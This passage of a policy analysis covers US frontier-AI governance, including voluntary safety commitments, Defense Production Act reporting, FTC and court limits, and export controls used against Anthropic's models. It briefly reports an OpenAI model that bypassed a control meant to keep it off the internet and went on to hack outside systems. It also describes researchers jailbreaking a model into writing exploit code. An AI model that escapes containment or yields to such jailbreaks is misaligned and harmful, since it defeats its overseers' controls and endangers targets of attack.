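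The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, or four questions out of 30, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Scores varied much more between commitments than these averages suggest. All sixteen companies reported on what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk listed in the commitments. They were also the only two to show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, and both earned that point through their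 testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

These scores don't directly measure whether companies broke their promises. The researchers gave a company a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting involved a promise to publish any. This matters most for weight security, where a careful company has good reason to keep its measures private. Some of the companies with zeros also do little model development, so they had little to protect.

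Other features of the method also raised scores. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the questions on labeling such content. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect.

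The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited the way they did business. If so, a good score may mostly mean that a company chose to promise what it was going to do anyway. The same doubt applies to the accord, because *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices the accord recommends.

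A company can also have a control that doesn't work. Deutscher notes that an OpenAI model involved in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, which is a point in favor of the accord's design, but the accord offers no remedy if a board ignores them too.

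Anthropic provides the clearest recent example of a company withdrawing a promise. Its safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whether or not its competitors did the same. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. The promise was part of the company's own policy, not an agreement with the government, but both kinds of commitment depend on the company's continued willingness to keep them. Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive as the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development. If the developer most sympathetic to a promise to pause will not keep it alone, it would be optimistic to expect more from the others.

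### The argument over soft law

Lawyers call arrangements like these soft law, and there is a serious case for them, most obviously their speed. Agencies produced the framework under Trump's June order in two months, and the executives signed their accord about a week after a dinner conversation. Congress has debated frontier AI for three years without passing a safety law. If a model might learn to hack banks this year, a modest commitment now may be more useful than waiting until 2029 for a strong law.

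Developers also know more about their models than the government does. The Federation of American Scientists observes that soft law involves companies in writing the rules that will apply to them, which they might otherwise oppose. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may also tell government testers things that its lawyers would withhold if a bad result could lead to a fine. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 commitments, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk.

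Voluntary terms are also easy to revise. Within two months, the White House corrected the narrow scope of the 2023 commitments for the next companies to sign. If Congress had made the same mistake in a statute, it would have had to pass another statute to fix it.

A voluntary agreement can also serve as a model for legislation. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework under the June order could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. The accord may help in a similar way, because six companies have now endorsed outside audits and independent board committees and would find it hard to tell Congress that either is impractical.

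The main reply is that a company can leave when compliance would hurt its business, which is exactly when the promise matters. Suppose Firm B's auditor finds a serious flaw a week before a major release, and fixing it would take three months. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, B could lose customers and investors by waiting. A voluntary agreement doesn't protect B from that competitor, which may never have signed it. This makes Anthropic's decision easier to understand. A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses, and the public gains little if a less careful company takes the lead. A rule that applied to every developer would ease the problem, at least among companies within its reach.

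Reputation puts some pressure on companies to keep their word. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But customers and investors can punish only the failures they hear about. The framework under the June order is secret, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, and auditors under the accord report to the company's board. Publishing more would make voluntary promises considerably stronger and would not require an act of Congress. Wang and colleagues recommend, for example, that companies report publicly on each commitment six months after making it.

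Soft law could also delay the statute it is supposed to prepare for. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability to show for it". If the government regards the problem as solved, as Sacks's reaction to the accord suggests it might, it has little reason to send Congress a bill.

Supporters of soft law are right that it is faster than legislation, and the government can collect promises while Congress works. Their points about expertise and revision are weaker as arguments against a statute, because Congress can set a duty and let an agency write and update the technical details with developers' help. Until Congress acts, the government can do little if a company changes its mind. Federal regulators may be able to treat a company's claim as deceptive if it says it is keeping a promise it has secretly broken, but they probably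 can't act if it openly announces that the promise no longer applies, as Anthropic did.

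## Reporting duties and regulation under existing statutes

Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from any company that was developing a sufficiently powerful model or showed that it intended to. Firm C, the hypothetical developer with no federal contract or signed agreements, would still have had to report, because the duty rested on the Defense Production Act and not on any sale to the government. Schumer's remark, taken literally, was therefore already wrong.

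### The reporting duty in Biden's order

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. A developer can't measure those abilities before it trains the model, so the order used computing power as a substitute until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The duty applied to:

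- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialized model can become dangerous with much less computing. A cluster at the third threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but the owner of such a cluster could still train a reportable model fairly quickly.

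Developers had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the order required results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and attempts to influence real or virtual events. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

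On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal covered American companies, their foreign branches and anyone in the United States. Each quarter they would notify the bureau of any large training run or cluster planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop. The proposal raised the connection speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second and left the biological models to a separate survey.

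The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the thresholds, all of them well funded, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours of work a year. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the use of computing thresholds. The thresholds are crude, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. But this matters less for a reporting duty than for a ban, since a company with a harmless model would lose only some staff time by reporting.

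The January survey met all three conditions for a binding rule: the companies had a duty, Commerce could enforce it, and anyone who willfully refuses a demand for information under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but a prison term would be serious for its executives. The permanent rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal that November, two months before Trump revoked the order.

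### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act originally had seven parts. In 1953 Congress let four expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. That ended the seizure procedure Truman's lawyers had found too slow. Three of the remaining powers could affect AI developers.

Section 705, the basis for the reporting duty, lets the president obtain information from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as needed to administer the Act. Officials can require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. Congress specified that they can use this power to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses the power to survey one industry at a time. Before Biden's order, the bureau had last surveyed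 the AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

**Priority orders.** The president can make companies accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other work when national defense requires it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up production of masks and ventilators. It could also use the power to make Firm C a contractor against its will, so a developer cannot always avoid the government's terms by declining a sale.

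But the power is designed to obtain products, and an official could use it to weaken safeguards as easily as to strengthen them. Hegseth threatened to use it to weaken Anthropic's safeguards. The company could have argued against such an order, because the regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale.

A related power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The Institute for Law & AI describes how a president might use the two powers to build a partial licensing system. Commerce could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or order those that didn't to work on something less dangerous first. The Institute says this would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before it, and thinks it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold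 War.

Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies that serve the national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. AI developers could use such an agreement to share findings about dangerous abilities or to set a common pace for larger training runs. Rivals could then pause together under that antitrust protection, but Firm C could still decline to join.

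Most of the Act, including the information power, expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. Renewal sometimes comes late, and the Act lapsed from October to November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, a later extension ran to September 30, 2026, and a few provisions, including Section 708, never expire.

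Congress appears to have briefly renewed the Act again. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap law funding the government until December 11 passed the Senate 90-6 and the House 370-48 and became law in early September. The text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a section extending the Defense Production Act. Neighboring sections extend other programs to December 11, so the Act probably expires then too.

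President Trump has continued to use the Defense Production Act, invoking it on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the Act was also going to a natural gas pipeline. The House of Representatives' *H.R. 7688* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would renew the Act for five years. As of early December 2026, a president could still use the Act to demand reports from AI developers, but that power would probably expire within days unless Congress acted.

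### The dispute over peacetime safety reporting

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act. One critic quoted by the Institute for Law & AI said that the Act "is about production… not restriction". Others objected that AI was not a national emergency. In *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense".

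Mark and Scher (2025) share part of this view in *Governing AI R&D*, even though they support government approval for new frontier models. They read the Act as a way to increase the supply of critical goods, and they doubt that a court would let a president use it to prevent future AI disasters.

In the Federal Register, Commerce defended the reporting duty as a way to learn what American industry could supply for national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, so Commerce said officials needed to know how many companies could produce the most capable models. They also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable model in military equipment could kill someone, and whether attackers could steal or disable them. Finally, Commerce argued that the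 defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

The claim that the Act requires an emergency is weak, because Section 705 contains no such condition and Commerce has surveyed industries in peacetime for decades. The argument about production is stronger, but Commerce had a reasonable answer for most of the information it requested, since a military customer needs to know whether a product works and whether an enemy could sabotage it. The connection to production is weakest for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, which were also the most important ones for public safety.

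The Institute for Law & AI considers the critics' main arguments "legally dubious" but finds Biden's use of the Act unusually aggressive. Earlier surveys captured an industry at one moment, whereas the order required ongoing reports. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. Nobody challenged the reporting duty in court before Trump revoked the order, so no judge ruled on whether it was legal.

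Even if Commerce was right, its power under the Act to ask questions was much narrower than a power to set safety standards. Suppose Firm C tests a new model, finds that it can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and decides to release it anyway. Under the proposed rule, C would have had to report the result and describe its safeguards. Commerce could have asked follow-up questions, but Section 705 would not have let it order C to improve the safeguards or delay the release. The public could not have pressured C either, because the Act keeps such reports confidential unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense.

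C might also have avoided reporting unfavorable results by not running the tests that could produce them. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the order called for the results of biological tests that a company "has conducted". Neither the order nor the proposed rule clearly required a company to run any test, and neither set a level of danger at which a model would fail.

The reports could still have been useful. Officials who learned of C's result before the model's release could have warned hospitals and laboratories, tried to persuade C to wait, or looked for another legal power to stop C. They could also have shown Congress what developers were finding, using reports that the developers could not lawfully falsify.

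### Agencies that might write safety rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over most commercial companies, including AI developers with no federal business. Section 5 of its founding statute prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead reasonable ones. That could cover a developer that breaks a promise while claiming to keep it. But Firm C could release a dangerous model without deceiving anyone, so long as it made no false claims about safety.

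The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company made no false statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The Institute for Law & AI compares a possible AI safety campaign to the FTC's work on data security. Congress never passed a general data security law, but the FTC sued companies with poor security, arguing that they had treated their customers unfairly. Most of them settled and agreed to adopt better practices and accept outside audits. Several settlements also required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data.

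The campaign shows that a broad old statute can produce real safety duties. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's basic theory in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. But this route is slow and uncertain. The FTC had to proceed one company at a time, usually after something had gone wrong. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. An order telling Firm C to develop models "safely" would have the same defect. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

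Catastrophic risks fit the unfairness test poorly. If criminals use C's model to attack a power grid, most of the victims will never have used the model. The FTC has sometimes sued companies for giving others the means to deceive people, and in 2024 it used that theory against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. After its membership changed, the commission set aside the order in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. Since a new commission can abandon the theory in a case about fake reviews, it is a fragile basis for rules about biological weapons.

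The FTC can also write general rules against unfair practices, but under a 1975 law it must have reason to believe a practice is widespread and must hold hearings if interested parties ask. A rule on pre-release testing would apply to a handful of companies, and the injuries from the worst risks have not happened yet.

The FTC has a stronger power to collect information. Section 6(b) lets it demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to ask OpenAI, Meta, xAI and four other companies how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. A president who lost the power to collect information under the Defense Production Act could ask the FTC to run a similar study of frontier models. But Section 6(b), like Section 705, would not let officials require a company to fix the problems they found.

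Other regulators have stronger powers over narrower subjects. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe medical device off the market, including one that uses AI, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify aircraft designs. As Mark and Scher point out, these agencies regulate uses of AI. If a hospital supplier builds diagnostic software on Firm C's model, the supplier must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. Firm C can release the model to the public without the agency's permission, since a general-purpose model is not a medical device just because someone could ask it about symptoms. No regulator of this kind covers a model's general ability to write malicious code or explain how to culture a virus.

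CAISI has the relevant expertise but lacks regulatory power because of the statute that governs its parent, NIST. That statute lets NIST develop standards and support voluntary ones, but, as Mark and Scher note, it does not let NIST enforce standards or penalize companies that depart from them.

### How courts would treat a testing rule

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to extend an old statute to frontier AI. The first, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 plan to reduce carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the agency base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency chose a system that moved electricity generation from coal to natural gas, wind and solar. The Court held that this general phrase did not clearly authorize the agency to restructure the energy market.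 It also noted that the agency had found the power in a rarely used provision and that Congress had repeatedly declined to create such a program. This was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine".

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects ordinary cases as well. Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the federal monitors on their boats. Under the 1984 *Chevron* precedent, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency has reasoned carefully and held the same view for years. If Congress has expressly left a matter to an agency's discretion, judges should respect that choice within the limits Congress set.

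Suppose Commerce now issues a rule under Section 705 requiring every developer to test each model above 10^26 operations for biological and cyber dangers before release. Firm C refuses and sues. Following *Loper Bright*, the judge looks for the best reading of Section 705. Commerce argues that ordering a test is one way to obtain information, and that the Act lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate". C replies that the section covers reports, records, inspections and testimony, all of which concern facts that already exist, and does not mention ordering a company to run experiments.

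C probably has the stronger argument. Commerce might do better to demand access to the model and run the tests itself, because the section allows officials to inspect "property". But that reading would be new, so Commerce couldn't point to a long history of interpreting the Act that way.

The major questions doctrine would be a further obstacle if a judge considered the rule important enough. Mark and Scher are certain that the doctrine would apply to a system of government approval for AI models, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. A duty only to run tests is a closer case, because the leading developers already run similar tests and the rule would not stop them from selling anything.

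If Commerce also banned the release of models that failed, it would be deciding which products one of the country's largest industries could sell. The rule would then resemble the plan in *West Virginia*, because an agency would be finding a sweeping power in an old provision while Congress considers bills on the same subject without passing them. A section about collecting information does not clearly authorize a ban, so Commerce would very likely lose in court.

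The government's best reply would be that the doctrine should not apply to national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in a 2025 opinion that the Supreme Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy. But in *Learning Resources* three justices, including Roberts, applied it to a law about foreign emergencies. An administration could hope that a majority would side with it in an AI case, but a developer would have good reason to sue.

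The reporting duty is much less vulnerable to either decision. Section 705 expressly mentions reports, the duty would have taken some staff time at no more than 15 companies, and no product would have needed the government's permission. The more a rule controls what developers do, rather than requiring them to report it, the weaker its basis in the Act.

Even an agency with clear authority could act too slowly. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review can take up to 90 days before an agency proposes a major rule and another 90 before it issues the final version, with a month or more of public comment in between. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies can require a separate approval that takes more than 200 days. Commerce planned to avoid that delay in 2024 by using an existing approval for its industry surveys, an option most agencies would not have. Mark and Scher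 therefore want Congress to give an AI regulator authority and also exempt it from some of these procedures.

### Two assessments of existing law

The Institute for Law & AI and Mark and Scher seem to disagree about the Defense Production Act. The Institute's 2024 survey ranks it first among existing powers, ahead of export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's authority. Mark and Scher consider the risk of losing in court too high for the government to depend on the Act, and conclude that "Congress must act".

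Much of the difference comes from what each measures. The Institute estimates how useful a power might be and how likely an administration is to use it. It declines to predict the outcome of lawsuits, which would depend on the details of the rule. Mark and Scher look for policies that will survive a lawsuit. The Institute also counts partial measures, such as tracking who is training large models, whereas Mark and Scher mainly ask whether the government can restrict a model's release. Both agree that existing powers could not support a full licensing system.

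They differ more on whether the reporting duty was lawful, and here the Institute is more convincing. Mark and Scher's strongest objections concern a system of approval, and they accept that the Act allows "compulsory information collection", which might extend to reports of large training runs. They are right that reports alone would not keep a dangerous model off the market, but that limit on what the power can achieve doesn't make the reporting duty illegal.

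The powers the Institute ranks lower would help only in unusual cases. For example, the government can block a foreign investor from buying an AI company, but most frontier developers are American and not for sale. The Institute also considers the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and the statutes against biological and chemical weapons. Each might apply to a particular model or misuse, but none gives an agency general authority over how developers test their models.

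The Institute suggests extending procurement conditions to companies like Firm C by forbidding government contractors to do business with any developer that ignores the government's safety conditions. This would put pressure on C through its customers and suppliers. The Institute calls the approach aggressive but thinks it would probably hold up in court. That prediction looks optimistic now that the government has conceded that Hegseth's similar ban on dealings with Anthropic had no statutory basis. A president could prepare a ban more carefully by issuing it under the 1949 purchasing law and tying it to the quality of what the government buys. But it would still have to survive review by the courts that rejected Biden's vaccine mandate, and it would apply to companies even further removed from federal purchasing.

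## Export controls and emergency powers

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners that use it to find and fix security flaws. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing either version to foreign nationals without a license, and the company shut both down for everyone. This order is the strongest counterexample to Schumer's claim. Commerce issued it under a statute and needed no contract with the company or promise from it, so it could have sent the same order to Firm C.

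### How Commerce can control one company's exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Many of the restrictions apply to a public list of more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An exporter checks the list to see whether it needs a license to send its product to a particular country. Other restrictions can apply to unlisted products if someone might use them for certain purposes, such as building missiles or helping a foreign intelligence service.

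The bureau can apply those purpose-based restrictions to a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, saying it now needs a license for exports it could make without one before. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

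An export can also happen entirely inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a colleague from India who is not a permanent resident, the regulations treat the transfer as an export to India, because the colleague could later take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick combined these powers in his letter to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The license requirement covered every foreign person in every country, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's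 foreign employees.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, since an email address and a payment card don't reveal citizenship. Guessing would have been reckless because willful violations of the Act carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Cutting off everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts.

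### The reasons for the order

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That fear had some basis, since Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group it identified as Chinese had used its coding agent to run an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations.

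The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, by Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused.

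Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. After more testing, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter.

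Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that CAISI handles such assessments for Commerce. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce stopped an unusual danger or overreacted to an ordinary flaw.

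### Whether using a model is an export

A developer that gives a model's weights to a foreign national has probably released technology to that person. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The bureau said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June.

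Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds further problems with Commerce's position. The deemed export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a technique called distillation. But the rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, distillation probably doesn't make sharing a chatbot's answers one either.

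Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a cyberattack tool could qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. This argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

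In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Its sponsors evidently thought Commerce needed more authority, but courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law.

The order was also much broader than its stated reasons. It cut off a law firm's staff in Canada on the basis of a regulation about military intelligence in a handful of countries. The 2018 Act sets out an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through interagency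 review and did not need to.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" the day before Bloomberg published the letter. After the text became public, the Harvard Law Review essay described the legal backing as novel and uncertain. Commerce would have a good argument for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use.

### How Anthropic restored access

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. Fable 5 stayed offline. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

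In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique Amazon found in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's public version is more detailed. The company promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to help with the tests, computing power for government research, and threat reports before publication.

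Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He set no criteria for that decision and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

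OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance first. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", arguing that such limits keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

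Nobody has identified a legal order behind the request, so OpenAI was apparently free to refuse. But it agreed two weeks after a Commerce order had effectively taken Anthropic's best models off the market. Fear of the same treatment may not fully explain its decision, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that order.

### The charge of de facto licensing

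The liberal Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both think the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. It worries that a president could abuse that control, for example by naming his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other party's, or by holding back a model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

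The Cato Institute calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an actual one. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, but it points out that the Food and Drug Administration must at least follow an established process and decide on technical grounds. With Fable and GPT-5.6, it argues, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

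Both organizations want Congress to replace the current arrangement, though with different laws. The Center wants a broad set of safeguards for frontier models. It would consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model if the government had to disclose any use of that power and courts could review it. Cato wants requirements that apply only to significant risks, with firm limits on the regulators.

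The administration says it responded to specific dangers. Kessler pointed to the June executive order, which is voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, as the current framework for releases. He expected more rules on frontier models but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". But when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer largely concedes the critics' point, because a developer can't safely treat a request as optional if the government may shut its model down for refusing.

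Still, "licensing" exaggerates how organized the system was that summer. The government had restricted two developers' releases without publishing an application process, criteria or deadlines, so its power was closer to an unpredictable veto over the most capable models.

### What export controls could require

The order to Anthropic was binding because Commerce could enforce it with criminal penalties. The executive can therefore stop Firm C from serving foreigners, and in practice perhaps from serving anyone. It is less clear that the executive can make C hire an auditor, report incidents or write a safety plan.

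The 2018 Act gives Commerce no general power to tell a company how to develop a model in the United States. But Commerce can attach conditions to a license, or withdraw a letter in return for promises, as it did with Anthropic. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity resembles an incident-reporting rule, and Commerce could try to obtain an outside audit in the same way.

Such a bargain covers one company, and its terms can stay private. The only sanction Lutnick mentioned was a new license requirement, which is too severe for a minor breach. If C filed a report one week late, Commerce would have to overlook it or threaten to shut down a product used by millions. War on the Rocks criticizes the government for lacking "proportionate remedies" and proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency.

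Commerce's leverage also depends on foreign access. Suppose C checks passports and sells only to American citizens and permanent residents. It could then keep its service running without a license, and an American criminal could still use the model to plan an attack. Export controls also wouldn't apply if C used a dangerous model only inside the company, with a staff of citizens and permanent residents. Few developers could work that way, because they employ many foreign researchers and sell abroad. But because developers rely on foreign researchers, the control can also be counterproductive. Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

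Open-weight models are even harder to control. The regulations generally exempt software that a developer has published without restrictions, so Commerce would have trouble acting once C posted its weights online. The control list also no longer has a dedicated entry for unpublished weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

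Commerce could set public standards without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials identify the technical features that worry them, they could put models with those features in a holding category on the control list. Every developer could then see whether its model needed a license. This would be fairer than private letters, but it would still govern only exports.

### Challenging an order in court

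Under the general statute on agency procedure, a company harmed by an agency's decision can usually ask a judge to set it aside as arbitrary. The export control provisions in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempt the Commerce Department from that kind of review and from the duty to seek public comment on its rules. Commerce must still offer a hearing on civil penalties, but to get one, a company would first have to risk a penalty by disobeying an order.

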